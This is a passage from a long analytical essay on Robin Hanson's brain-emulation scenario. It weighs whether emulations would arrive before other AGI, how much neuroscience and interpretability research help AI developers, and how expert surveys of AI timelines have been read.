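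If so, the algorithm could be far simpler than the adult brain it produces, just as the code that trains a language model is far shorter than the list of numbers the training produces. A rough count of information makes this plausible. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the wiring of a human brain at about two petabytes, at 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses. The human genome, which has to specify how the brain learns and how to build the rest of the body, holds less than one gigabyte. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a genome does nothing without a cell to read it. A short algorithm can also be very hard to find. But most of the two petabytes must come from outside the genes, and experience is the obvious candidate.

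Building an em requires both the algorithm and the two petabytes, but brain-inspired AI requires only the algorithm, because the network can start untrained and learn. Byrnes therefore expects that anyone trying to build an em would come to understand the brain's learning well enough for somebody to build brain-like AGI first.

Even a complete human connectome on a hard drive might not make up the difference. Byrnes lists several reasons why an em could take years longer:

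- Computer chips may run the algorithm best in a form quite unlike neurons. New AI could simply use that form, but an em's makers would have to translate the person's existing memories into it, perhaps with losses.
- When researchers understand most of the algorithm but not all of it, they can fill the holes with artificial parts and have a working AI, though not a copy of anyone.
- A person's memories may depend partly on things that a connectome leaves out, such as which genes are active inside each neuron.
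- An adult brain has spent decades learning to run one particular body and may adapt badly to another.

He thinks ems might be the only AGI for a few years, given an already mapped connectome, very good secrecy and some luck.

A commenter on the net-harm essay who shares this view of the cortex goes further and calls emulation without understanding totally impractical. The commenter says that the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it simulates each transistor in the chip. *Pong* doesn't fit Hanson's comparison with old software well, because it had no program to port. Its engineers wired the rules of the game into the circuits, and the brain is arguably more like that than like a pension program. But an emulator doesn't have to work at the level of transistors, and Shiu and colleagues' fly model suggests that copying without much understanding can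 work for reflexes. Nobody has yet made it work for learning, which is the subject of Byrnes's argument.

The argument also rests on a contested theory. Byrnes describes the connectomics essay as his own opinions rather than a consensus. If the cortex runs many different learning rules in different places, there may be no short algorithm to find. In 2023 he expected language models to level off before they could transform the world. If they don't, AGI could arrive without help from either emulation or brain-inspired AI. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he discusses why the brain-inspired route to AGI might be the most plausible one.

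### Why Byrnes still wants brain maps

Despite these views, he wants faster progress in mapping brains, because he thinks a map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned and gives only indirect evidence of how it learned it. In machine-learning terms, the map is a list of trained parameters without the training code. He also estimates that neuroscientists have published hundreds of thousands of papers on the structure of the cortex, so he expects another map to add little.

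The hypothalamus and brainstem are different because they contain many small circuits that each do something specific. The commenter on the net-harm essay estimates that there are a few thousand groups of neurons and that specialists carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries. A connectome would help specialists choose which groups to study, and some of those groups presumably underlie compassion and other social instincts. Byrnes wants researchers to understand these instincts before anyone understands the cortex, so that the builders of brain-like AGI know how to give it similar ones.

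If he is right, connectomics is a rare kind of research that brings ems closer without bringing other AI much closer, and spending more on it would widen the knowledge gap. But his view of the cortex is less convenient for Hanson, because if the data needed to work out the learning algorithm are largely available already, the missing piece is a theory. Someone could find that theory even if emulation research were held back or done carefully.

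The net-harm essay is less sure about maps. It agrees that a connectome alone would not produce an em, and says it might or might not help AI developers. The essay is confident, however, that projects that get all the way to a human em would produce something dangerous before they finished, whatever mix of research got them there.

### Eth's three routes

Like Byrnes, Eth (2017) looked for a technology that would help emulators more than their rivals. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* compares three routes: AGI designed from scratch, AGI that borrows loosely from the brain, and ems. All three need better computers, and the first also needs AI research. The other two need neuroscience, but brain-inspired AI needs more conceptual understanding of the brain, while ems need more detail about it.

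Eth argues that only ems are likely to require nanoscale neural probes. These hypothetical devices would be small enough to record activity inside and between the cells of a living brain, and researchers could use large numbers of them at once. He points out that neurons compute within their branches as well as in their cell bodies, that they use some 200 uncommon signalling chemicals, and that they can influence each other through electric fields without a synapse. He doubts that anyone could work all this out from dead tissue and cells in a dish, as Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed. The builder of a brain-inspired AI can ignore most of these details, or write a different algorithm that does the same job.

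Early probes would give ems a better chance of arriving before brain-inspired AI, which gets ahead if neuroscience advances while probes lag behind. Eth acknowledges that probes would also help brain-inspired AI arrive before AI designed from scratch. He still thinks they would make brain-inspired AI less likely to come first, because he expects ems and brain-inspired AI to arrive close together, so a few years are more likely to change which of them is first.

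Suppose that, without probes, brain-inspired AI would arrive in 2060, ems in 2063 and AI designed from scratch in 2075. If probes bring brain-inspired AI forward by five years and ems by ten, ems arrive first, in 2053, two years before brain-inspired AI. But if probes bring both forward by ten years, brain-inspired AI still arrives first, in 2050. Eth doesn't estimate how far probes would bring either one forward, and there is reason to worry about the second case. Probes could record how synapses change in a living brain over days. That would supply the missing data on update rules, which, if Byrnes is right, are what builders of brain-inspired AI most need.

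According to Eth, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued instead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that it might be better to promote AI designed from scratch, even if ems were the safest of the three, because progress towards ems will often also be progress towards brain-inspired AI. Bostrom considered brain-inspired AI the most dangerous, since it would be messier than AI designed from scratch and would lack the human values built into an em. He also argued that ems would only postpone a dangerous transition to more powerful designed AI. Eth answers that fast, capable ems would manage that transition better than biological humans.

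### What an AI developer could use

An em needs several inputs, and whether research on one of them helps other AI depends a great deal on which input it is.

| Input | What it gives an emulator | What it gives a builder of other AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of a human brain | The particular person, with their memories and skills | Little for learning, more for drives and social instincts |
| Atlas of cell types | Which equations to use for each cell | Some hints, many of them already published |
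| Models of fast signalling | Seconds or minutes of realistic activity | Little new ability, perhaps cheaper hardware |
| Update rules | An em that can learn a job | Possibly a better way for machines to learn |

Scans are the most expensive input and probably the least likely to lead to other AI first, followed by cell-type atlases. Biologists already have maps of which genes are active in each type of cell in the mouse cortex, so AI developers who wanted this information could have been using it for some time.

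Brain emulation depends heavily on models of fast signalling, but AI developers have less use for them because their artificial neurons are already simple, easy to train and need little compute. Brain research might still make AI more efficient. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous and colleagues hope that chips designed more like brains could run AI on very little power, making it cheaper and so a stronger competitor to ems. But this gain would come from borrowing a general principle of the brain's design, which doesn't require an accurate model of any particular neuron.

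The argument is strongest for update rules. Fellous and colleagues point out that large language models learn on only two timescales, during a long and expensive period of training and then during use, when their weights don't change. Attempts to make them keep learning tend to damage what they learned before. People update their memories every day and consolidate them during sleep, mostly without losing the old ones, and AI developers very much want to know how.

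Still, a rule for synapses isn't a method of learning. Neuroscientists have known about spike-timing-dependent plasticity for more than twenty years, and the leading AI systems don't use it. The 2026 memo describes the data an emulator would need as a huge collection of cases, each recording how a neuron of a given type and state changed after certain inputs over a certain time. She could train a model to reproduce these cases and put it in her em without learning why the changes add up to memory. An AI developer with the same model would still have to find out which details mattered.

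AI developers could start work as soon as someone published the update rules, so their head start would last from then until ems became cheap. If update rules really are the last input to arrive, developers will have had them for a short while before the first em runs. According to the memo, even with a superintelligent AI doing the planning, it would take two to four months to check an emulation in mice and another two to four to scan a human. Human scientists would surely need years, and ems would still have to become cheap after that.

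### A hundred million dollars and one day

The main reply is that AI developers have hardly used neuroscience so far. An appendix to the memo, mostly written by Anthropic's AI model Claude, tries to measure this by sorting twenty major innovations in deep learning by how much each owed to the study of brains. Two had a strong debt: the idea of a neural network, and convolutional networks, which process images in a way loosely inspired by the visual cortex. Five had a weak debt. The other thirteen had none, including backpropagation (the standard way of training networks) and the transformer (the design behind today's language models). One of the five with a weak debt was an algorithm for learning from rewards, which came almost a decade before the best-known evidence from dopamine neurons.

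By a generous count, neuroscience accounts for perhaps 20% of AI progress over the field's whole history, but only about 5% over the past fifteen years and almost nothing over the past five. The memo estimates an average of 3% for the future, with zero as the single most likely figure.

It then asks how much of that contribution an extra $100 million for emulation would buy. Call neuroscience's share of AI progress f, the years until AGI T, the investment I, and annual spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience S. Over T years, neuroscience saves f·T years of work, and the investment pays for a fraction I/(S·T) of the neuroscience, so

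time saved = f·T × I/(S·T) = f·I/S

The number of years until AGI cancels out. The memo puts S at $1–2 billion. With f at 3% and S at $1.4 billion, the time saved is about 0.002 years, or a little under a day. In the memo's low and high cases, it is about five hours and about four days.

No plausible change to f alone makes the time saved large. The memo also considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience produces a breakthrough worth five years of AI progress. That is one year per decade on average, which raises f to 10% and the time saved to between two and three days. Even if all AI progress were due to neuroscience, the time saved would be 26 days.

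The size of the investment matters much more. The net-harm essay is about projects that succeed, and an em would cost far more than $100 million. For $10 billion, the same formula gives eleven weeks with f at 3% and almost nine months with f at 10%. These figures may be too high, because much of the money would go on microscopes and proofreading, which help AI developers very little. They may also be too low, because the formula treats every dollar of neuroscience as equally useful to AI. If only a tenth of present spending bears on how brains learn, a dollar spent on update rules would count for ten times as much as the average dollar.

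A small average can come from a rare but large effect. A one-in-2,000 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years also averages out to about one day. Someone deciding whether to fund a small project might reasonably ignore that chance, but it would be harder to ignore if a hundred such projects were under way.

The memo and the essay therefore disagree less than they seem to. The memo extrapolates from a period when neuroscience had little to offer AI developers. The essay's author agrees that developers have taken little from neuroscience, but thinks this is because the field hasn't got very far, and that it would change as researchers came close to an em. Past innovations can't show whether it would. The memo's small number doesn't help Hanson much either, since the memo's author expects other AGI to arrive before ems without help from neuroscience.

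Animal emulations could provide better evidence long before anyone scans a person. If researchers emulate a mouse that learns as real mice do, AI developers will be able to try its update rules in their own systems. If those systems then learn continually without forgetting, and do so better than with any method engineers had found on their own, brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before human ems. If developers study the mouse for years and find nothing they can use, Hanson's wide gap will look much more likely.

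## What working emulations would teach about building better minds

Once an em is running, neuroscientists no longer lack data. They can read the voltage of every simulated neuron, change any synapse, and go back to a saved copy when a change goes wrong. People trying to build something better than an em could take apart a working general intelligence as often as they liked, and whatever they learned would bring radically better AGI closer. Hanson expects them to learn fairly little, while some of his critics expect brain science to advance faster than it ever has.

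### Reading a compiled program

Programmers write source code, which has named parts and sometimes comments that explain it. A compiler turns this into object code, the instructions that a processor carries out, and the names and comments disappear. Anyone who has the object code can run and copy it, but to change it usefully they first have to work out what thousands of unlabelled instructions are for. This is even harder with spaghetti code, where each part depends on many others in no obvious order.

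Hanson (2016) thinks a brain is spaghetti object code. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, an exchange on the Extropy mailing list, he asked readers to imagine dozens of financial programs from decades ago that all do similar work and survive only as object code. It would be very hard to extract from them a generic financial program that did the same jobs, and he thinks it would be just as hard to extract a generic mind from a collection of ems.

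He therefore doubts that inspecting brain circuits and trying out variations would come close to doubling the pace of AI research relative to other fields. He compares AI with other fields because a fast-growing em economy would speed up all research, and he is estimating only the extra help AI developers would get from having ems to study. Even a doubling would only halve the em era, not end it within hours. But Hanson bases his estimate on his judgement of how much someone can learn from a tangled program they didn't write, rather than on a calculation.

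Hanson was answering Rafal Smigrodzki, who had spent several years looking for genes that wire up part of the brain. Smigrodzki objected that brains organise themselves, unlike financial programs. Like Byrnes, he thought researchers need to find only a few principles of learning, because experience supplies the rest. Hanson replied that many ordinary programs also learn from data, and that anyone given dozens of old statistical programs in object code would have the same problem. He added that nobody knows whether the brain has only a few principles, or whether its parts are all written in the same "language".

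This reply is only partly convincing. A compiled learning program is as hard to read as any other compiled program, but it may be short, and engineers sometimes work out what short compiled programs do. So how hard the brain's software is to understand depends on how much of it is a learning method and how much is built-in detail.

The comparison also overstates how much AI developers need to understand. A programmer who can't follow a rival's compiled database may still work out how it sorts records so quickly, and copy that method. If studying ems showed how people keep learning without overwriting what they already know, AI developers might gain a great deal without understanding the rest of the brain.

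### Why brains may be more tangled than software

Hanson also has a theory of why brains should be especially hard to take apart. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he compares two ways of keeping a complicated system manageable. A modular system has few dependencies between its parts, so a change to one forces few changes to the others. An abstracted system replaces many similar parts with fewer, more general ones that do the same work.

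Programmers with plenty of free memory can handle a new task by writing a new program and connecting it to the old ones at a few points. This is quick and keeps the parts separate, but programmers spend little time looking for the best way to organise the whole. Brains evolved under tighter limits. They don't separate software from hardware, so gaining a new ability meant losing an old one, doing existing work more compactly, or adding tissue, which takes up space and burns energy. Hanson argues that eons of these limits produced software that is less modular than ours but much better integrated. He thinks this is why brains can handle such a variety of tasks and keep working after local damage.

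If he is right, AI developers couldn't take planning out of an em and put it into another system, because planning would share its machinery with many other abilities. Experiments would also be hard to interpret, since a change in one place would have effects throughout the brain.

He proposes a test of the theory. Programs written by other programs should be even more modular than those people write, less well organised, and quicker to "rot", meaning that they become harder to adapt as they age. A commenter on the post agreed, and gave the example of code that tools generate from the design of a database. Programmers rarely edit such code and instead regenerate it when the design changes. But that is weak support, because they would do the same with perfectly organised code if they could regenerate it as easily.

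It is also unclear how modular brains are. Smigrodzki pointed out that a brain-machine interface with a few hundred electrodes can move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord, which suggests that some parts can be separated quite cleanly. Hanson answered that this one example doesn't show that brains are any more modular than most software. *Modularity is the Bedrock* (2026) argues that AI designers should copy the brain's modularity to overcome problems such as AI's tendency to forget old skills when it learns new ones.

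Language models fit badly into Hanson's contrast between brains and software. He mentioned software derived from statistical analysis of large datasets, but only as a small part of the total. A language model has a fixed number of parameters to hold everything it learns, so it faces a shortage much like the one he describes for brains. Its internal parts also tend to serve many purposes. If shortage produces integration, then training can produce in months something like what Hanson attributes to eons of evolution. The brain's integration would then give ems less of a lead over other AI than he supposes, even if it made ems as hard to understand as he fears.

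### A laboratory full of copies

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the most enthusiastic account of em research in his *Book Review* (2016) of *The Age of Em*. He argues that brain science is held back today because it is very hard to open someone's head and change things without killing them, and because governments would object if you tried. Ems would remove both obstacles. Researchers could run randomised controlled trials on thousands of copies of the same person and reload any that died.

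Researchers could also give ems the equivalent of psychiatric drugs. A real drug spreads throughout the body, so doctors setting the dose must weigh its benefit to the mind against its harm to organs such as the heart or liver. An em has no heart or liver, and a simulated drug could act on one small region of the brain.

Identical copies make experiments much cheaper. Researchers who compare a treated group with an untreated one need roughly

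n = 16σ²/δ²

subjects in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of size δ, if scores vary between subjects with standard deviation σ. Suppose a treatment raises people's scores on some test by 3 points and scores vary by 15. That takes 400 people per group. Copies that start from the same saved state differ only by the noise in their brains and whatever happens to them afterwards. If their scores vary by 1.5 points, four copies per group are enough. The result might hold only for that one person, so researchers would have to repeat the trial on copies of other people, but they could still test far more ideas than anyone can now.

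Ems would also let researchers run experiments faster. Smigrodzki (2016), in *sciam blog article*, estimated that altering a mouse's genes and observing the effect takes from six months to a couple of years, while a programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes, about 50,000 times faster than the six-month experiment. He thought this difference explained why AI had advanced so much faster than neuroscience, and he expected AI to keep advancing faster until researchers could experiment on neuronal circuits in computers. Ems would make that possible. An experiment on learning would still have to give the em time to learn, but an em running at a thousand times human speed would get through six months of learning in less than four and a half hours.

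Ems would therefore very likely speed up neuroscience enormously. It is less clear that they would speed up AI, because AI developers now use so little neuroscience. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told Quanta Magazine, in *AI is nothing like a brain and that's OK* (2025), that AI was about "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. Developers who take one of those routes might find most results from em laboratories interesting but useless.

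Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, says in *AGI Timelines* (2016) only that "maybe" knowledge from experiments on ems would guide AI research better. He is more confident that cleverer researchers would speed it up. He cites a suggestion by the economist Garrett Jones that raising a country's average IQ by 40 points would raise its productivity by 50%, and he presumes that AI research depends on intelligence more than driving a truck does. So he finds it fairly plausible that smarter ems would more than double the pace of AI progress, even if no one learned anything from looking inside them.

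Hanson's limit applies only to inspection and experiment, so McCluskey's estimate doesn't contradict it. But separate advantages multiply. If experiments on ems, cleverer researchers and better test data each sped up AI research by 50%, together they would make it about 3.4 times as fast, even though none of them alone would come close to doubling the speed.

### What full access has taught so far

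The failure to explain the worm *C. elegans* from its wiring diagram is weak evidence for Hanson's view, because the diagram leaves out signals and changes, and a working em would have to include whichever of these matter. The failure is a reason to doubt that a scan alone would explain a mind, but we can infer little from it about what people could learn from a complete, running model.

A better comparison is Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), which analysed the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and an early Atari games console, as if it were a brain. Another group had already photographed the chip's silicon, worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment, and they treated three games, *Donkey Kong*,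 *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

They began by disabling transistors one at a time to see which games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game needed and another didn't, but a careless experimenter might have concluded that some of them were specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

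Other standard methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, though they had no direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like brain waves, but these were only a by-product of the computation. A method for tracing how regions influence one another was partly right, but it missed the effect of the accumulator, which holds the chip's running results, on the registers. An analysis of all the transistors at once did identify the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Even together, these results fell short of what an electrical engineering student knows about how a processor works.

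The study nearly demonstrates Hanson's point about porting software, because a group that copied the chip's wiring could run *Space Invaders* without learning from the copy how a processor computes. The chip should have been easier to understand than a fly's brain, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness and far fewer parts.

But Jonas and Kording couldn't do everything that an em researcher could. They studied only the first moments of each game, and they note that disabling transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one addition. Someone working with an em can get much closer to this by asking it to do the same sum ten thousand times from the same saved state. They also used fairly simple methods that neuroscientists had developed for patchy data. Their failure shows that more data won't make those methods work, but it is much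 weaker evidence about the methods people would invent if they had ems.

Their standard of success may also suit chips better than brains. They were looking for a neat hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and adders form a processor. In *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, Chirimuuta (2022) argues that explaining brains at separate levels rests on an analogy with engineered objects. Engineers build chips in levels so that they can understand them. If brains have no such levels, em researchers might never find the kind of explanation Jonas and Kording wanted, but they might still learn plenty that is useful.

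The closest existing comparison to an em is a large language model. It can do a wide range of tasks, nobody wrote its rules by hand, and its developers can read, copy and alter every number inside it. Such models are no longer completely opaque, as Jonas and Kording wrote in 2017 that the more complex artificial networks still were. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models reached particular answers. They trained a more readable network to stand in for parts of the model, mapped how its internal features influenced one another, and checked the map by altering the corresponding features in the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California,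 it answered "Sacramento".

This is real understanding of a kind the chip study never reached, but it comes in small pieces. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why their team had moved away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. It is also hard to name a large jump in language models' abilities that came from looking inside one. Developers have mostly improved them with more computing power, more data and new training methods, as Hanson would expect.

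Studying ems would differ from studying language models in an important way, though. A language model's developers wrote its training method, and they look inside the model to find out what the training produced. People who study ems to build better AI would mostly want to find out how the brain learns. They wouldn't need to read an em's memories of school if they could find out how it learned there, and that might be a much smaller problem. So the record on language models is good evidence that a person's knowledge would stay hard to decipher, but weaker evidence that the brain's way of learning would.

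### Improving an em without understanding it

Language models also show that people can greatly improve a mind-like system without understanding it, and ems might improve in the same way. Hanson allows for a little of this, since his account of the fall in em wages assumes about a thousand useful mind tweaks. If trial and error could go much further, altered ems could become far better than any human while people understood the brain no better than they do now.

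Suppose that one random change in a thousand makes an em 1% more productive, and that testing each change takes a month of the em's time. A company makes a thousand copies, changes each in a different way, keeps the best one, and repeats the process with copies of it. About seventy successful rounds would double the em's productivity. At a thousand times human speed, those rounds would take two days, and the copies would do about 5,800 years of work in total. That would be a small expense for a company that could sell millions of copies of the result.

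The assumptions are questionable. A test that wrongly passes one useless change in twenty will pass about fifty useless changes for every real improvement, so the company would have to repeatedly retest every change that passed. Changes that help separately may do harm together, especially if the brain is as integrated as Hanson thinks. If the easy gains run out after ten rounds, the em ends up only 10% better.

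Brains evolved to tolerate the injuries that animals suffer and survive, but they may not tolerate the changes an experimenter would try, such as making every synapse of one type 5% stronger overnight. Most random changes would probably do nothing or do harm, and since each copy is a person, the search would leave many people with damaged minds. Some ems might agree to this, and a company that found one willing em could run its experiments on copies of that em.

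The potential gains from tweaking an emulation depend partly on what tweaks can change. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson divides a system into content, which people can change without disturbing the rest, and architecture, which they can't. The more content builds up around an architecture, the harder it is to alter that architecture. This suggests that trial and error would find better settings for a human brain but would never produce a new kind of mind.

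The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputes the idea that old software grows inflexible, and gives the example of Linux. Its author wrote it for one type of personal computer, and after decades of patching it runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. Hanson answers that systems like this grow large because their core architecture stays the same. He may be right, but that offers little reassurance for his scenario, because if a brain could improve as much as Linux has while keeping its architecture, its descendants could put ordinary ems out of work.

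Enlarging the brain would be a more drastic experiment. Smigrodzki argued that the genetic difference between chimpanzee and human intelligence must fit into much less than nine megabytes, and guessed that it might be as little as nine kilobytes. If such a small change made so much difference, another might too. But genes act while a brain is growing, and extra cortex added to an adult em would have no connections or function. It would probably work best in a child, which the company would then have to raise. At a thousand times human speed, twenty years of childhood would take about a week, so the experiment is feasible in calendar time, but the first few children would face a terrible risk.

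### When an altered em stops being an em

Alexander doubts that employers would leave ems recognisably human for long. He expects them to give their workers simulated stimulants, which would keep them focused without the addiction and health problems that real stimulants cause, and perhaps to control the workers' reward centres directly. Ems who wanted to think only about work would outcompete the rest. Eventually, he thinks, ems would be "effectively inhuman" and would not fall in love.

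Whether the em era would then be over depends partly on what counts as an em. Imagine that ems become cheap in January. By March, most of them run on permanent stimulants and have lost interest in sex, friendship and leisure. By September, the best workers have a third more cortex and no memory of having been human. In December of the following year, someone finishes a non-em AGI that can do all their jobs for less. If an em is anything descended from a scanned brain, the era lasts 23 months. If an em must still think roughly as the original person did, the era lasts eight months at most, and if it must also have ordinary human motives, two.

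Hanson seems to lean towards ancestry when he discusses competition. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he suggests that by the time artificial software is as well integrated as a brain, the "descendants of brain code" may have become better organised too. He counts their success as a long future for brains. In his book, he says it isn't clear whether an em's identity fades gradually or breaks at some point as copies grow more different.

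However, ancestry is a poor test for most of the book's predictions. Hanson describes ems who take breaks, marry, retire, trust copies of themselves and take pride in their teams, and he bases all this on what we know about people. In the imagined history, these predictions would fail in March, although his predictions about hardware costs, dense cities and rapid growth might hold for another 21 months. McCluskey similarly says that "something stranger" could happen without making Hanson's whole analysis obsolete.

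Under a test based on how the ems think, the era could also end before the knowledge gap closes. The September workers could take most of the jobs from ordinary ems even though nobody had learned how to design a mind, and radically better non-em AGI might still need almost as much research as it did in January.

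## How far each route has been thought to have to go

Hanson's emulation era can happen only if ems become cheap while radically better AGI is still far away. How likely that seems depends on forecasts for both routes. His own forecast for non-em AGI is unusually long, and is based on answers to a question he began asking AI researchers in 2012.

### Five to ten percent in twenty years

Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, partly at NASA. Almost twenty years later, in *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson (2012) guessed that the field had since covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability, at least in the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. A few people at a conference he attended on probability in AI, who had also been in the field twenty years earlier, roughly agreed. Until 2017, he kept asking experts he met at workshops and private events for similar estimates.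 He asked about each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could pick an area because it had done well.

If a field covers a fraction p of the distance in T years and keeps up the same pace, the number of years left is

T(1 − p)/p

When T is 20, an answer of 5% leaves 380 years and an answer of 10% leaves 180. Hanson's usual figure of two to four centuries is for the whole journey, including the twenty years already spent, but the difference hardly matters. The spread of the answers matters more:

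| Field | Expert | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell | 5% | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan | 10% | 180 |
| Natural language | Claire Cardie | 20% | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings | already past human level | 0 |

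Most of the other answers were 5% or 10%. Henry Kautz gave 10% for language, so the estimates from two experts on that subject were a century apart.

To estimate a date for human-level AI from these answers, Hanson has to assume that experts can judge how far they are from a level nobody has reached, that AGI will arrive roughly when the typical field reaches human level, and that the pace of progress stays the same. The result is extremely sensitive to the last assumption. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in twenty years while its pace grew by 2% a year. The second decade would have brought about 22% more progress than the first, which an expert looking back could easily miss. But if that growth continued, the field would reach human level in about 100 more years, instead of the 380 it would take at a constant pace. If the pace grew by 5% a year, it would take about 52.

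Hanson's experts didn't agree about the pace either. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) counts about fifteen experts in his sample. Four thought their field was speeding up, three that it was steady and two that it was slowing down. The others didn't answer, or perhaps Hanson didn't ask them.

### What larger surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016. It asked how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered in that time. Extrapolating from 107 answers gives a median of 36 years to human level, counted from 2020. The same method gives 372 years for Hanson's sample.

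Hanson suggested by email that this might be because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. AI Impacts checked, and experience did make a large difference:

| Time in the field | Respondents | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

Newcomers may be easier to impress, but the same pattern would appear if most of the progress were recent. Someone who joined in 2011 would be measuring five fast years, while someone who joined in 1990 would be averaging those years with many slow ones. Two-thirds of the respondents said that progress in their field was accelerating, which is some evidence for this second explanation. If it is right, the veterans' longer memories would make their extrapolations worse. Eight veterans are too few to show which explanation is correct, and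 even they gave less than half of Hanson's figure.

People's answers also depend on whether they are asked for a date or a distance. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that surveys asking when human-level AI would arrive got answers of thirty or forty years, though most fields had apparently covered only 5% or 10% of the distance in the past twenty years. She suggested that Hanson's small sample might have drawn on slow fields or researchers who were hard to impress. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving gives "people Robin Hanson happened to ask" as an example of a sample not selected by objective criteria.

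Scott Alexander made a stronger complaint in his *Book Review*, that Hanson demanded rigour from forecasts of AI but hardly any from forecasts of ems. Hanson acknowledged that AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within fifty years, but set aside surveys of hundreds of them in favour of informal conversations. His estimate of roughly a century for ems relied on a few hopeful articles by futurists, and Alexander found no sign that he had asked a single neuroscientist.

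Hanson preferred his own question because people who imagine how a project will unfold are often far too optimistic. He wanted an outside view instead, which is a forecast based on how fast similar work has gone. In *AGI Timelines*, Peter McCluskey checked this preference against the advice of forecasting experts. They recommended balancing the two kinds of view, and gave him no reason to think that either careful sampling or a strict outside view would win a forecasting contest.

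Progress toward emulation can be measured in the same way. In 1986 the largest complete wiring diagram of a nervous system was the worm's, with about 300 neurons, and by 2024 it was the fly's, with about 140,000. A human one would have 86 billion. Counted in neurons, the field covered less than 0.0002% of the distance from worm to human in 38 years, and at that rate the rest would take 23 million years. Counted in factors of ten, it covered almost a third, and the rest would take about 82 years. A neuroscientist could honestly give either answer. An AI researcher asked about analogical reasoning has the same problem, and also lacks a unit like neurons to count. The second answer is close to Hanson's estimate of a century for ems, but it covers only the wiring diagram, and the worm's diagram has not yet led to a faithful emulation of the worm.

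In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson called the scenario's likelihood an auxiliary topic and claimed less expertise on it than on what would happen if cheap ems came next. He defended the value of em lives at some length, but not his choice of survey. The physicist Richard Jones had objected that evolution had no reason to give brains a clean level of detail for an emulator to copy, and that an em would need a molecularly accurate model of how brains develop and change. Hanson answered in *Age of Em Criticism*, a round-up of reviews, that brain scientists do see familiar design principles at work in brains. That may be true, but we can't infer from it when anyone will finish an em. Even Anders Sandberg, who has worked on emulation for years and liked the book, complained in his review that Hanson had put too little effort into making emulation plausible.

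### Building without copying

Alexander also argued from the history of engineering. People built cars by working out the physics of combustion, not by imitating the proteins in muscle. The Wright brothers took inspiration from birds, but their aeroplane didn't flap its wings. Power stations burn coal or split uranium rather than copying how cells get energy from food. If machines usually come before an understanding of the biology they replace, we should expect machine intelligence to come before a copied brain.

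These examples are good evidence that engineers can often avoid copying biology, but each machine does only one of the things its biological counterpart does. An aeroplane can fly, for example, but it can't lay eggs or perch on a twig. A machine that has to do nearly every human job must match the original across a much wider range, so copying looks more attractive there. People have also used plenty of biology without understanding it. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was, and surgeons can transplant a heart without being able to build one. Hanson's picture of an em as ported software fits these cases. But yeast and transplanted hearts are still made of working cells, and an emulator has to replace every cell with equations. Emulation is therefore like a transplant in that it uses something people don't fully understand, but like a mechanical bird in that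 it has to recreate what living cells do without using them, which researchers haven't managed even for a worm.

Alexander also expected AI progress to speed up because a richer world would spend more on it. But Hanson argues in his book that more research funding usually buys much less than a proportionate increase in progress. Alexander checked one citation for this and found a paper on government funding of crop research. McCluskey pointed out that Hanson also cited a study of all research spending in thirty countries. Even if Hanson is right, more funding could still speed up progress. If a hundredfold increase in funding made progress only five times as fast, 380 years would become 76.

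### The typical field and the best method

Hanson used the median answer because he thought human-level AI would need human-level ability in most fields. McCluskey distinguished two kinds of field. Some, such as vision and language, are tasks an AI must be able to do. For these the median is reasonable, or perhaps even optimistic, since the slowest task could hold everything up. Other fields are guesses about how to build intelligence. If one guess is right, the others don't need to make any progress, because researchers will abandon them. McCluskey's example was genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating evolution and already looked fairly obsolete beside neural networks in 2016.

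Hanson's rule about using old definitions addresses a real problem, since people who look back tend to pick out the areas that flourished. But McCluskey thought that some of the changes in what researchers worked on reflected increased wisdom rather than fashion, and that a survey of the old fields would count work on dead ends as a lack of progress. He still found it somewhat plausible that the median was informative, since Hanson got similar answers for both kinds of field. He concluded that, given Hanson's assumptions about ems, there was maybe a 15% chance that Hanson was basically right about the timing of non-em AI.

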